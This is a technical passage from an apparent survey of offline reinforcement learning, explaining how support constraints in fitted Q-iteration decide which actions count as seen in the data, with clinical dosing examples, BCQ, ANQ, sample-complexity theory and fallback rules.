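| Fixed radius | at least k recorded transitions have action a and d(s, sᵢ) ≤ ρ | ρ, k |
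| Nearest neighbours | at least k of the m recorded states nearest to s have action a | m, k |
| Clusters | N(c(s), a) ≥ k | number of clusters, k |
| Probability threshold, absolute | b̂(s, a) ≥ τ | τ |
| Probability threshold, relative | b̂(s, a) ≥ τ · max b̂(s, a′) | τ |

In these formulas, d is the distance between two states, c(s) is the cluster that contains s, and N(c, a) is the number of times action a occurs in cluster c. The last two rows use b̂(s, a), an estimate of the probability that the behaviour policy takes a in s. The table uses m for the number of neighbours, which most papers call k, because k already stands for the count threshold.

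### A fixed radius

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, use the simplest version of the radius rule, with a count threshold of one. (This is a different paper from the one by Liu, Agarwal and colleagues discussed earlier, though Liu and Brunskill worked on both.) They call an action *eligible* in state x if the batch D contains it in some state within a distance δ:

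A(x; D, δ) = {a : D contains a pair (x′, a) with dist(x, x′) ≤ δ}

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences. In the formal definition, the recorded state must also come from the same step of its trajectory, so a patient's state at the third decision is compared only with other patients' states at their third decisions. The paper's experiments drop this condition and compare states from any step.

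With a threshold of one, a single odd record, such as a mistyped dose, makes its action eligible for every patient within the radius. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) guard against this in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* by requiring a minimum number of neighbours with the same action.

The theory counts each trajectory at most once, by its first state inside the radius, because records from the same patient in consecutive hours are not independent evidence. The implementation instead counts every neighbouring record, which makes the averages less noisy. The two counts can differ greatly with hourly data, since fifty similar records might come from two patients.

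### The nearest recorded states

The nearest-neighbour rule fixes the number of recorded states and lets their distance vary, so it can permit actions recorded only in distant states. In the six-transition batch, action A occurs at states 0.50, 0.78 and 0.82, B at 0.10 and 0.20, and C at 0.52. With m = 3 and k = 1, the neighbours of state 0.80 are 0.78, 0.82 and 0.52, so the rule permits C because of a record 0.28 away. With m = 5 it also permits B, because of a record 0.60 away, and the target is again inflated to 1.8.

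Liu and colleagues considered this rule but rejected it because the m nearest neighbours can be very far away. An action may then appear to have local support when nobody in a nearby state took anything like it. The rule always finds m neighbours, so it gives no warning when this happens.

When data are plentiful, the rule can err in the opposite direction. Suppose 1,000 recorded patients are almost identical to the present one, and 20 of them received a certain drug. Those 20 examples are decent evidence, but if m is 10, the ten nearest patients will include none of them about four times in five, and the rule will then exclude the drug.

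Zhao and Lai (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, search for neighbours separately for each action. Their estimate for action a is the average target over the m nearest states in which someone took a, which amounts to FQI with nearest-neighbour averaging as the regression. This never excludes an action, because every action has m nearest examples, however distant. They don't need a constraint because they assume that the behaviour policy takes every action in every state with at least some fixed positive probability, which is rarely close to true in medical records.

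### Clusters

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues cluster the recorded states with K-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that the states lie close to their nearest centre. The program assigns a new state to the cluster with the nearest centre and looks up how often each action occurs there. With 100 centres, this takes 100 distance calculations per state, however large the batch.

The weakness of clustering is that two nearly identical patients on either side of a border between clusters can have no permitted action in common. The six recorded states form three clusters, {0.10, 0.20}, {0.50, 0.52} and {0.78, 0.82}, with centres at 0.15, 0.51 and 0.80. The border between the first two is at 0.33, so the rule permits only B in state 0.32 but only A and C in state 0.34. Yet the recorded state nearest to 0.34 is 0.20, where the action was B.

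Clusters also differ in width. K-means tends to put more centres where there are more data, so a cluster in a sparse region may combine patients who have little in common, even if an action's count there looks sufficient.

The definition of an action also complicates this decision. Clinicians control four settings on the machines, and each can go up, go down or stay the same, which makes 81 combinations. To avoid spreading the data over all 81, the method learns a policy and counts support separately for each setting. It can therefore permit an increase in blood flow and a decrease in oxygen in the same hour, even if no clinician ever made both changes together.

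### Thresholds on the estimated probability

*POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020) uses an absolute threshold. Its method recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, and it prohibits any treatment whose probability under the estimated behaviour policy is below 3 per cent. There are 20 possible treatments, so the most likely one always has a probability of at least 5 per cent, and at least one treatment is always permitted.

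Futoma and colleagues estimate each treatment's probability by counting how many of the patient's 100 nearest neighbours received it. A threshold of 3 per cent therefore requires at least three of those neighbours to have received the treatment. This is the same as a nearest-neighbour rule with m = 100 and k = 3, and it has the same problem with distant neighbours. If none of the neighbours received the treatment that the patient actually received, they set its probability to 3 per cent, just enough to pass.

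A relative threshold compares each action's probability with that of the most common action in the same state, so it can permit very different actions from an absolute threshold. Suppose that in one state doctors choose among three actions with probabilities of 90, 6 and 4 per cent. An absolute threshold of 5 per cent permits the first two, while a relative threshold of 0.3 requires a probability of at least 27 per cent and permits only the first. In another state, doctors choose evenly among 25 actions, so each has a probability of 4 per cent. The absolute threshold permits none of them and the relative one permits all 25. The second result is what went wrong with Rawat's random seller.

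Some behaviour policies can make a probability threshold unhelpful, even when the probabilities are exact. Liu and colleagues tested their method on a simulator of brain tumours under chemotherapy, where the only decision each month is whether to give the drug. The simulated doctor follows a nine-month schedule 70 per cent of the time and otherwise decides at random, so the scheduled choice always has a probability of 85 per cent and the alternative 15 per cent. A threshold below 15 per cent permits both choices in every state, and one between 15 and 85 per cent permits only the scheduled choice, so no threshold permits departures from the schedule in some states but not in others.

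With real records, the probabilities must be estimated, and extrapolation error can return through those estimates. A neural network trained to predict doctors' choices returns a probability for any state, including one unlike anything in the batch. If it gives an untried action a probability of 10 per cent in such a state, the action is allowed, and the Q-function has to estimate its value without data. Liu and colleagues note that these estimated probabilities can err either way, permitting actions that lack support or excluding actions that have it.

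The estimates are hard to check because the true probabilities are unknown. For patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proposes using the treatment frequencies among each test patient's 150 nearest neighbours in the test data as the target. It measures error as half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between estimated and target probabilities, which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for no overlap. But the target is itself a nearest-neighbour estimate, so if the 150 neighbours are far away, a low error shows only that two methods agree about patients who aren't very similar.

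### Two rules applied to one sepsis patient

Liu and colleagues compare a radius rule with an absolute probability threshold, using one patient's records from a public intensive-care database. Doctors chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), giving 25 possible combinations. The researchers follow the patient through a sequence of states and mark which combinations each rule permits.

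The two rules permit different treatments. The radius rule is stricter than the probability threshold in some states and looser in others, so raising or lowering the threshold alone couldn't make them agree.

The researchers estimated the probabilities from nearest neighbours (100 in their sepsis experiments), so the comparison is in effect between a radius and a number of neighbours. Differences in data density probably explain much of the disagreement. If only five records lie within the radius, the radius rule permits at most five treatments, while the probability rule also uses 95 neighbours further away. If 1,000 records lie within the radius, the radius rule permits a treatment that occurs only twice among them, but that treatment's 0.2 per cent share would fail even a 1 per cent threshold.

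The comparison shows that a reader who knows only that a policy "stays within the data" can't tell which treatments that policy may recommend. It doesn't show which rule is better, because it covers one patient and nobody knows which of the extra treatments would have helped.

### Evidence from policy search and from FQI

Liu and colleagues used the radius rule in policy search, not in FQI. Policy search adjusts the policy directly, without a Q-function, to raise an estimate of the policy's return. The estimate gives more weight to recorded trajectories whose actions the new policy would be likely to take.

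The constraint solves a different problem there. A policy can raise its estimated return by choosing, for the sickest patients, treatments that none of them received. Those patients' trajectories get a weight of zero, so their bad outcomes don't count in the estimate. In one of the paper's examples, half the patients can get a reward of 1 with the right action, while the other half get −1 or −5 whatever the treatment. The best possible average is 0, but a policy has an estimated value of 1 if it chooses an action other than the recorded one for every patient with a poor outcome. Restricting the policy to eligible actions keeps some weight on the neighbourhood of every recorded patient, provided the policy doesn't change too abruptly between similar patients.

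The radius rule helped considerably in the tumour simulator. On a scale from 0 for random dosing to 100 for the best policy that ordinary reinforcement learning found with access to the simulator, the nine-month schedule scores 68. Over five runs, policy search averaged 96 with the radius rule and 77 with a probability threshold, and the results with the threshold varied far more from run to run. The sepsis experiment tests the radius rule less directly because Liu and colleagues also required every action to have an estimated probability above zero. A treatment therefore had to be eligible under the radius rule and also occur among the 100 nearest neighbours.

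FQI can use the same permitted sets, but the experimental results are harder to apply to it, because one wrongly permitted action can also inflate the targets for earlier states.

Two of the other rules have been tested directly inside FQI. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues tested cluster counts on children's records, although their version lets unsupported actions keep some probability, and Rawat tested a relative threshold on simulated pricing. Sharma and colleagues came fairly close to testing the radius rule. Their method permits an action in a continuous state if enough similar records contain it and the average return of those records is at least as high as that of all similar records. It then picks the permitted action with the highest average. But these are returns under the behaviour policy, so the method improves one decision at a time and never computes targets from its own earlier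 estimates. It therefore doesn't show how a radius rule behaves over many rounds of FQI.

### What more data does when the radius stays fixed

Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed radius δ, the eligible set grows to include every action that the behaviour policy could take in the state as more data is collected. If doctors have some chance of giving a treatment in state x, the nearest recorded state in which they gave it gets closer to x as records accumulate, until the distance drops below δ.

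The theorem as stated makes the stronger claim that the set converges to exactly these actions. The proof shows only that the set comes to include every action possible at x. It doesn't rule out that the set also includes actions that doctors take only at other states within the radius.

We can test this with an action that is common at one edge of a neighbourhood and harmful at its centre. Suppose states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and doctors give treatment B half the time in states below 0.42 but never in states above it, because they know that it does harm there. With a radius of 0.1, the neighbourhood of state 0.50 runs from 0.40 to 0.60, so it includes the strip from 0.40 to 0.42, where B is common. About one in 100 of all recorded decisions is a use of B in that strip. More data therefore make B more likely to be wrongly eligible at 0.50, with a chance of about 10 per cent with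 10 records, 63 per cent with 100, and over 99.99 per cent with 1,000.

A larger count threshold only delays the mistake until there are more records. If the rule requires ten examples, B almost never passes with 100 records, passes about half the time with 1,000, and nearly always passes with 3,000. The value estimate doesn't correct the mistake either. All the examples of B come from states where it works, so a regression tree will give B the same high value at 0.50 however many examples there are.

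Liu and colleagues' own method has some protection, at least in theory, because they separately assume that every policy under consideration takes only actions that the behaviour policy could take in that state. This assumption rules out B at 0.50. FQI has no such assumption, so the permitted set alone must exclude B there.

Requiring an action to make up a minimum share of the neighbouring records, instead of a minimum number, would exclude B. B makes up 5 per cent of the records around 0.50 at any sample size, so a minimum of 10 per cent excludes it. That minimum also excludes a treatment that doctors actually give to 5 per cent of patients at 0.50. Another way to exclude B is to shrink the radius as the batch grows, slowly enough that the number of records inside it still increases. In this example, no records of B remain inside the radius once it is below 0.08.

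A bound by Sharma and colleagues for their one-step method shows the same limit in general form. With probability at least 1 − p, their policy falls short of the behaviour policy by no more than

V_max/(1−γ) · √(ln(M/p)/(2k)) + 3ε

Here V_max is the largest possible value, k is the count threshold, M is the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover the well-recorded part of the data, and ε is the largest difference in the same action's value within one neighbourhood. More data allows a higher k, which shrinks the first term, but only a smaller radius can reduce 3ε. If B is worth 2 at 0.42 and −1 at 0.50, ε is at least 3, and the bound allows a loss of 9 or more no matter how much data there is.

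### Units and scaling

So far the distance has been taken for granted, but it determines which patients count as similar. A made-up example has two recorded patients and one new one. Each state consists of mean arterial pressure, in millimetres of mercury, and lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise as sepsis gets worse. Some hospitals report lactate in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and others in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL.

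| Patient | Pressure | Lactate (mmol/L) | Treatment | Distance, lactate in mmol/L | Distance, lactate in mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60 | 2.0 | to be chosen | – | – |
| 1 | 61 | 6.0 | vasopressor | 4.1 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 66 | 2.2 | fluids | 6.0 | 6.3 |

With a radius of 7 and lactate in mmol/L, both recorded patients count as similar, so the permitted set is {vasopressor, fluids}. With lactate in mg/dL, patient 1 is far outside the radius and the set is {fluids}. Under a nearest-neighbour rule with m = 1, the same change of unit switches the set from {vasopressor} to {fluids}. Choosing a different radius can't fix this, because changing the unit reverses which patient is nearer.

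The usual remedy is to standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 10 mmHg for pressure and 2 mmol/L for lactate, patient 1 is 2.0 away and patient 2 is 0.6 away, in either unit. A radius therefore has meaning only for a given scaling. Liu and colleagues tried radii from 0.0001 for balancing a simulated pole up to 1.0 for sepsis, while Sharma and colleagues used 10 for patients with low blood pressure.

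Many laboratory values have a long upper tail, and a few extreme patients can inflate the standard deviation so much that ordinary differences hardly count. Futoma and colleagues therefore add 1 to each measurement and take the logarithm before they standardise. A rise in lactate from 1 to 2 mmol/L then counts for about 4.7 times as much as a rise from 10 to 11, which seems medically reasonable. But adding 1 makes the result depend on the unit again, and the same comparison in mg/dL gives a factor of 6.8.

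### Which variables should count most

Standardising gives every variable the same influence, whether or not it matters for the decision. It can also count the same measurement twice. The states in Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues' study contain both the current level of each variable and its change since the previous hour, so after standardisation a small hourly fluctuation can separate two patients as much as a real difference in their condition.

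Clinicians can set weights instead. With advice from an intensive-care doctor, Futoma and colleagues define the distance between two patients as

d(o, o′) = Σ wᵢ (oᵢ − o′ᵢ)²

Blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness have a weight of 5, lactate 4, heart rate and creatinine 3, and platelet count 1. The weights multiply squared differences, so a difference of one standard deviation in blood pressure counts as much as a difference of about 2.2 (√5) standard deviations in platelet count. The sepsis study with 150 neighbours also gives extra weight to lactate, blood pressure, fluids and an organ failure score.

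Futoma and colleagues also add eleven variables that describe earlier treatment, such as the last dose and the total over the past eight hours, and give each the top weight of 5. This helps with the problem of drugs that are still active, because patients with different treatment histories seldom count as similar. The added variables probably also make the permitted sets smaller, since doctors tend to continue a treatment they have already begun.

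### Many variables

Every added variable makes similar states harder to find. For example, 10,000 recorded states might be spread evenly over a unit cube, with two states counted as similar if they differ by at most 0.1 on every variable. A state well inside the cube then has about 2,000 similar records with one variable, 400 with two variables and 3 with five variables. With ten variables, the expected number is 0.001. At that point a radius rule permits almost no actions, and a nearest-neighbour rule permits actions taken in states that are not similar.

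When states have many variables, a small change in the radius can also turn a strict rule into a very loose one. Liu and colleagues' sepsis data have 44 variables per state. If these were standardised, independent and normally distributed, a radius of 7 would include fewer than 1 per cent of all other patients, and a radius of 10 about 75 per cent. Real measurements are correlated, which makes the problem milder but does not remove it.

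Zhao and Lai study a method that learns the Q-function from neighbours. To bring the error down to ε with d variables, it needs a number of records proportional to 1/ε^(d+2), apart from logarithmic factors, and they argue that this dependence on ε is the best possible under their assumptions. Halving the error then takes 16 times as much data with two variables, 128 times as much with five, and about 70 trillion times as much with 44. These are worst-case figures for problems in which every variable matters, so they are a strong reason to leave out irrelevant variables.

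A program could also learn which differences matter. Liu and colleagues suggest a learned representation for very high-dimensional states, and Sharma and colleagues suggest a bisimulation distance, which treats two states as close if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states. Both leave this for future work. Learning the distance would solve the problem of units and could let the program ignore irrelevant measurements, but the program has to learn it from the same batch. If no one gave a treatment to a certain kind of patient, we can't tell from the batch whether those patients would respond to it as others did. The program may then treat the two groups as similar because they responded alike to the treatments both received, and permit the untried treatment even if these patients would respond to it differently.

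### Missing measurements

Calculating the distance between two states requires a value for every variable, but medical records have many missing values. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues replace each missing value with the variable's mean before standardising and clustering the data, so they treat a patient with no measurement for a variable as average on it.

In the lactate example, suppose nobody measured patient 1's lactate and the mean is 2.4 mmol/L. The program fills in 2.4, although the true value was 6.0. Patient 1's standardised distance from the new patient falls from 2.0 to 0.2, which is less than patient 2's distance of 0.6. The treatment given to a much sicker patient is now the best-supported choice for someone with normal lactate.

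Leaving out the missing variable has a similar effect, because the comparison then uses only blood pressure, and patient 1 is the closer match on that. Futoma and colleagues' model of how patients change over time can use the available measurements without filling in the missing ones, but this doesn't determine how to compare two patients who had different tests. Whether a measurement is missing is somewhat informative, because doctors are more likely to order a test when they are worried about the result. A variable that records whether anyone ran the test would help separate such patients, but it would add a dimension.

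## Continuous actions

The rules in the previous section count how often each of a few distinct actions occurs. Many actions are instead quantities that rarely repeat exactly, so the constraint needs a tolerance for actions as well as a similarity radius for states. For example, doctors often set an infusion rate per kilogram of body weight, so two patients hardly ever receive exactly the same amount, and a robot controller practically never applies the same motor force twice. If "seen" meant an exact match, the only permitted action in a recorded state would be the one in its own record, and the update would only estimate the value of the recorded behaviour. With a count threshold of two, no action would be permitted in any state.

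Continuous actions also make the maximum harder to compute. The algorithm can compare the values of five doses directly, but with a continuous dose it has to find the highest point of a curve for every next state in every round. For a single dose, the program can check 100 evenly spaced values. With regression trees, it can find the exact maximum by checking one value per step, since the estimate is a step function of the dose. But 100 values for each of three motors make a million combinations per next state. The usual shortcut is to train a second network to choose the action, as DDPG does, but this network also tends to find untried actions with overestimated values.

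### Dividing actions into bins

The simplest way to handle a continuous action is to divide its range into intervals and treat each interval as one action. All the earlier rules then apply. For example, the sepsis data have five levels of fluid and five of vasopressors.

Binning prevents the algorithm from distinguishing between doses in the same bin. Suppose a bin runs from 2 to 6 mg and ten similar patients received a dose in it. Eight received 3 mg and had a return of 1, and two received 6 mg and had a return of −4. The bin's average is 0, so the policy prefers a neighbouring bin with an average of 0.2, although 3 mg gave the best results on record. If the policy did choose the 2 to 6 mg bin, someone would still have to pick a dose within it, and none of these patients received the midpoint of 4 mg. The same bin can also represent different treatments for different patients, for example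 if doctors give the sickest ones doses near its upper end.

Narrower bins lose less precision, but each contains fewer examples. With ten bins per motor, three motors have 1,000 possible combinations and six have a million. Counting support separately for each motor avoids this growth, but can permit combinations that never appear in the data.

Dividing continuous actions into bins doesn't replace the constraint either. Fujimoto and colleagues binned each action dimension in their robot batches and tested DQN, a standard Q-learning method for discrete actions. DQN could choose any bin, whether or not the batch supported it. Its value estimates were less stable than their constrained method's, and it failed to match the behaviour policy in at least one of the four tests.

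### Sampling plausible actions

Their constrained method is batch-constrained deep Q-learning, or BCQ, the neural-network version of the tabular BCQL. It learns to generate actions that resemble the recorded ones, and chooses among them in three steps:

1. A generative model draws n candidate actions for the state.
2. A second network shifts each candidate by at most Φ in each dimension, in the direction that raises its Q-value.
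3. The algorithm takes the shifted candidate with the highest Q-value.

BCQ restricts actions this way in the next state when it computes a target and in the current state when it acts.

The generative model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. During training, an encoder compresses a recorded state and action into a few random numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. After training, the decoder takes a state and new random numbers and generates an action similar to the recorded ones. It generates common actions more often than rare ones. An action with a probability of 1 per cent appears among ten candidates less than 10 per cent of the time, so BCQ will usually overlook a good but rare treatment.

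The shift gives BCQ access to actions near the candidates without drawing a huge number of candidates. Together, n and Φ set how far the method can depart from imitation, from roughly copying the recorded behaviour with one candidate and no shift to approaching ordinary Q-learning as n grows and Φ spans the whole action range. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on a batch of expert data, the policy got worse and the value estimates became less stable. The shift may not be necessary. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that two later methods left it out and performed just as well.

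BCQ matched or outperformed the behaviour policy in all four tests, using the same settings throughout. Plain imitation was the only method that outperformed BCQ, and only on expert data. But with slightly different settings, some runs with a simulated running robot became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the batch.

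BCQ never compares the candidate actions with the records, so it can't reject one that was never recorded. If half the doctors give 0 mg and half give 10 mg, a generative model that averages the two doses will propose 5 mg, and the Q-network has to extrapolate its value. The generative model also doesn't check whether the state itself is rare, so Liu, Agarwal and colleagues later added a state filter.

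The researchers also tried a method without a generative model. They trained four or ten Q-networks and a policy that chose the actions for which the networks' value estimates differed least, though these estimates can be close even for actions the networks have no data for. The value estimates were stable, but the policy didn't keep to the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

### More candidates, more overestimates

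Drawing more candidates raises the chance of including a good action, but also the chance of including an overestimated one. Suppose that in some state each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being good, with a true value of 1, and a 2 per cent chance of being harmful, with a true value of −1 but an estimate above all the others. Otherwise its true value is 0, and the Q-network estimates this correctly. The algorithm then takes a harmful action whenever it draws one.

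| Candidates | Chance of drawing a good action | Chance of taking a good action | Chance of taking a harmful action | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 41% | 38% | 10% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 65% | 54% | 18% | 0.36 |
| 20 | 88% | 59% | 33% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 36% | 64% | −0.27 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 13% | 87% | −0.73 |

With n candidates, the chance of taking a harmful action is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance of taking a good one is 0.98ⁿ − 0.88ⁿ. The average true value peaks at about ten candidates, but the estimated value keeps rising with n, so it can't be used to choose n.

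BCQ reduces this problem by training two Q-networks and giving more weight to the lower estimate. Its target is

r + γ max [λ min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁, Q₂)]

where the outer maximum runs over the shifted candidates in the next state. Suppose the networks give a poorly covered action values of 1 and 5, and both give a well-covered action 2.5. A plain average would prefer the poorly covered action, at 3. With λ = 0.75 its value is 2, and the well-covered action wins.

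If λ were 1 and the networks' errors were independent, both would overestimate the same harmful candidate only 0.04 per cent of the time, and about 4 per cent of sets of 100 draws would include such a candidate. But the networks learn from the same batch and targets, so they share many errors and the protection is weaker.

### Neighbourhoods around recorded actions

The *Adaptive Neighborhood* paper avoids the generative model by starting from the recorded actions themselves. Its basic constraint permits every action within a distance ε of one that the batch contains for the state:

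C(s) = {ã : ‖ã − a‖ ≤ ε for some a with (s, a) in the batch}

The paper's algorithm, ANQ, then gives each recorded action its own radius:

radius(s, a) = ε · exp(−α A(s, a))

A(s, a) is the *advantage*, the estimated value of the action minus the estimated value V(s) of the state, and α sets how strongly the radius depends on the advantage. With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, advantages of 1, 0 and −1 give radii of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.27. The researchers reason that good actions tend to cluster together, so a small radius keeps errors small there, while poor actions are more scattered, so a wider search may find something better.

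This rule gives an action recorded once the same radius as one recorded a thousand times if their advantages are equal. The search is also widest around the actions that did worst, which seems risky for drug doses because doses close to a harmful one may be even more harmful. The researchers accept that their rule may not be the best and suggest taking uncertainty into account.

ANQ finds the maximum in two steps. First, a network outputs a shift for each recorded action, chosen to increase the action's Q-value minus a penalty for the size of the shift. The penalty is heavier for actions with a high advantage. A large enough gain in Q-value can outweigh the penalty, so in practice the radius does not strictly limit the shift.

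A regression then fits V(s) to the Q-values of the shifted actions, weighting squared errors by τ where V is too low and by 1 − τ where it is too high. If the Q-values are 0 and 1 equally often, τ = 0.9 gives a V of 0.9, close to the maximum, while ordinary regression would give 0.5. V(s′) replaces the maximum in the target. The final policy imitates the shifted actions, with more weight on the better ones.

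When states are continuous, most recorded states have only one recorded action, so ANQ can't compare recorded actions within a single state. It can compare actions only because the network for V gives similar states similar values. ANQ has no explicit similarity radius for states and no count threshold.

### The case against density and support constraints

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning* claims advantages over two common kinds of constraint. A *density constraint* keeps the policy's action probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy. If doctors give a good treatment 10 per cent of the time and a bad one 90 per cent, a policy that may change each probability by at most 20 percentage points can give the good treatment at most 30 per cent of the time. The paper proves a general bound on the best return achievable under such a constraint, and this bound depends on the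 behaviour policy's own return.

A *support constraint* is the absolute probability threshold from the previous section, under which the policy could always give the good treatment. To apply it, the algorithm has to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities or learn to sample its actions, as BCQ does. This is difficult when there are many action dimensions or several distinct habits in the data. The neighbourhood constraint is meant to permit nearly the same actions without a model of the behaviour policy.

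According to the supporting theorem, with enough independent actions recorded in one state, the neighbourhoods cover every action the behaviour policy might take there and extend at most ε beyond those actions. The number of recorded actions needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε^d as ε shrinks, where d is the number of action dimensions. When states are continuous, each state usually has only one recorded action, so the theorem doesn't directly describe the situations in which ANQ is useful.

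The experiments use D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot simulations. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table shows averages of the published scores, with five random seeds per data set. CQL uses a density constraint, BCQ and SPOT use support constraints, and IQL computes its targets only from recorded actions.

| Data sets | CQL | IQL | BCQ | SPOT | ANQ |
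|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, with expert data (6) | 98.4 | 100.4 | 102.5 | 102.3 | 105.3 |
| Movement, without expert data (9) | 46.6 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| Finding the way through a maze (6) | 36.3 | 65.4 | 23.8 | 59.9 | 73.6 |

ANQ has the best average in every row and the highest score on 12 of the 21 data sets. All five methods do about equally well with expert data, but they differ much more on poorer data and in the mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot has to join parts of different trajectories to reach the goal.

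This comparison is weak evidence about the constraints themselves, because other parts of the algorithms evidently matter a great deal. BCQ and SPOT both use a support constraint, yet they differ by 19 points on movement data without experts, while ANQ leads SPOT by only 4.

The tests that change only ANQ's neighbourhoods are more informative. As the researchers widened the neighbourhoods, scores rose and then fell, and the value estimates diverged in some runs with very wide ones. On mixtures of expert and random data, an adaptive radius worked better than a fixed one. In other tests, however, making the radius depend too strongly on the advantage could lower the score. ANQ's lead over the other methods grew as the share of expert data fell and, in the mazes, as the researchers discarded more data.

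### What the theory requires of the data

Most theory of FQI with continuous actions concerns the unconstrained algorithm, so it shows how much data the method would need without permitted sets. In *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007) replaced the maximum with a search through a restricted set of policies for the one with the highest average Q-value. They proved what they believed to be the first finite-data bounds for such problems.

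Standard proofs compare how often the learned policy takes an action with how often the batch contains it. In *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026) show why this comparison fails for continuous actions. A greedy policy might choose exactly 4.37 mg, but if recorded doses vary continuously, the probability of that exact dose is zero and the ratio is infinite. They therefore replace the exact dose in the comparison with a small window around it. If every 1 mg interval in the dose range has a probability of at least 10 per cent in every state, a window of half a milligram on each side gives a ratio of at most 10. A narrower window raises the ratio, but a wider one adds error because the Q-function's error can vary within it.

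If the error changes at most in proportion to the change in action, the best window gives a loss that shrinks like N^(−1/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of transitions and d the number of action dimensions. Halving the loss then takes 8 times as much data when the action is a single dose and 32 times as much when it controls three motors, compared with 4 times when there are only a few distinct actions. Under the bound of Antos and colleagues, it would take 256 times as much for a single dose. Haußmann and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on the new exponent in general. They say that the AI model Claude proposed and proved several of the results, including this one, and that they verified the proofs.

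Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, study actions that are whole curves, such as a motor's force over time. Even a window doesn't help much here, because recorded curves may almost never come close to the one the policy chooses. Their condition instead requires that the recorded actions can reveal errors in the Q-function that would matter for the policy's actions. For example, if the value is known to be linear in the dose, records at 1 and 3 mg determine the value at 6 mg. In one of their examples, the policy's curves always stay some distance from every curve the behaviour policy could produce, but FQI still converges to the best policy.

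That result depends on choosing the right family of Q-functions. If the drug becomes toxic at 5 mg, the straight line is wrong at 6 mg, and the records contain no evidence of it. Lin and colleagues also ran FQI on a simulated pendulum. The learned curves were further from the recorded ones than new curves from the behaviour policy were. They measured how much the Q-function still changed between the last two rounds. With a neural network, the change was about as large at the learned curves as at the recorded ones. With a kernel method, the ratio between the two rose as the data grew, so the same distance from the data can affect one regressor more than another.

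Neither 2026 paper tests its conditions on patient records, but we can compare them with what such records usually contain.

| Requirement | Would a clinical record meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every dose has a minimum probability density in every state (Haußmann and colleagues) | No. Doctors avoid some doses for some patients. |
| Each round uses new transitions (Haußmann and colleagues) | No. FQI reuses the whole batch. An older argument allows this for independent transitions, but those from one patient are not independent. |
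| The algorithm finds the exact maximum (Haußmann and colleagues) | Yes for one dose with trees. Rarely for several continuous settings. |
| Errors in the Q-function change gradually with the dose (Haußmann and colleagues) | Often plausible, but doubtful near a toxic threshold. |
| The next state varies randomly, without piling up on particular values (Haußmann and colleagues) | Not if the state includes the last dose. |
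| Patients are independent of one another (Lin and colleagues) | Roughly. |
| A patient's distant records are nearly independent (Lin and colleagues) | Yes for stays of limited length, though the constant in the bound may be large. |
| One transition can magnify errors only slightly (Lin and colleagues) | Unknown, and hard to check from the batch. |

The minimum density is the most serious obstacle, because it requires the wide experimentation that the action constraint is meant to make unnecessary. A constrained method would presumably need the minimum density only within the permitted sets, but neither paper proves this.

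Including the last dose in the state, as the earlier medical examples do, causes a less obvious problem because the doctor's choice of dose then determines part of the next state with certainty. Haußmann and colleagues have a separate bound that allows this, but its exponent includes the number of state variables as well as the number of action dimensions. With ten state variables and one dose, halving the loss would take about 8,000 times as much data, and the minimum density would still be necessary.

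## What to do where the data give too little support

A constrained algorithm regularly encounters actions with too few similar examples, and sometimes states where no action has enough. Researchers have proposed four fallbacks, which differ in the value they assign to the next state and in what the finished policy does.

In the table, P is the permitted set in the next state s′, b̂(a) is the estimated probability that the behaviour policy takes action a there, and v is the lowest possible return. The target is always r + γV(s′).

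| Fallback | V(s′) | Policy in a state with no support |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the action | max Q(s′, a) over a in P | Undefined |
| Give it the lowest value | max over all actions, with v in place of Q(s′, a) for every a outside P | All actions tie |
| Keep its estimated probability | Σ b̂(a) Q(s′, a) over a outside P, plus [Σ b̂(a) over a in P] · [max Q(s′, a) over a in P] | Random draw with probabilities b̂ |
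| Hand the decision back | The average return that people achieve from s′, if no action qualifies | A person decides |

The constrained update described earlier excludes actions with too little support. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues instead assign them the lowest value, v = 0. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced the rule of keeping the baseline policy's probabilities for these actions, and Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues built that rule into FQI for children on life support. Sharma and colleagues hand the decision back to people.

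### One next state under three rules

In state 0.80 of the six-transition batch, the estimates were 0.8 for A and 2.0 for B, although B's true value is −1. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore C and suppose that the behaviour policy takes A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent.

| Situation | Exclude | Lowest value, set to 0 | Keep probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B lacks support | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
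| A and B both lack support | undefined | 0 | 0.92 |
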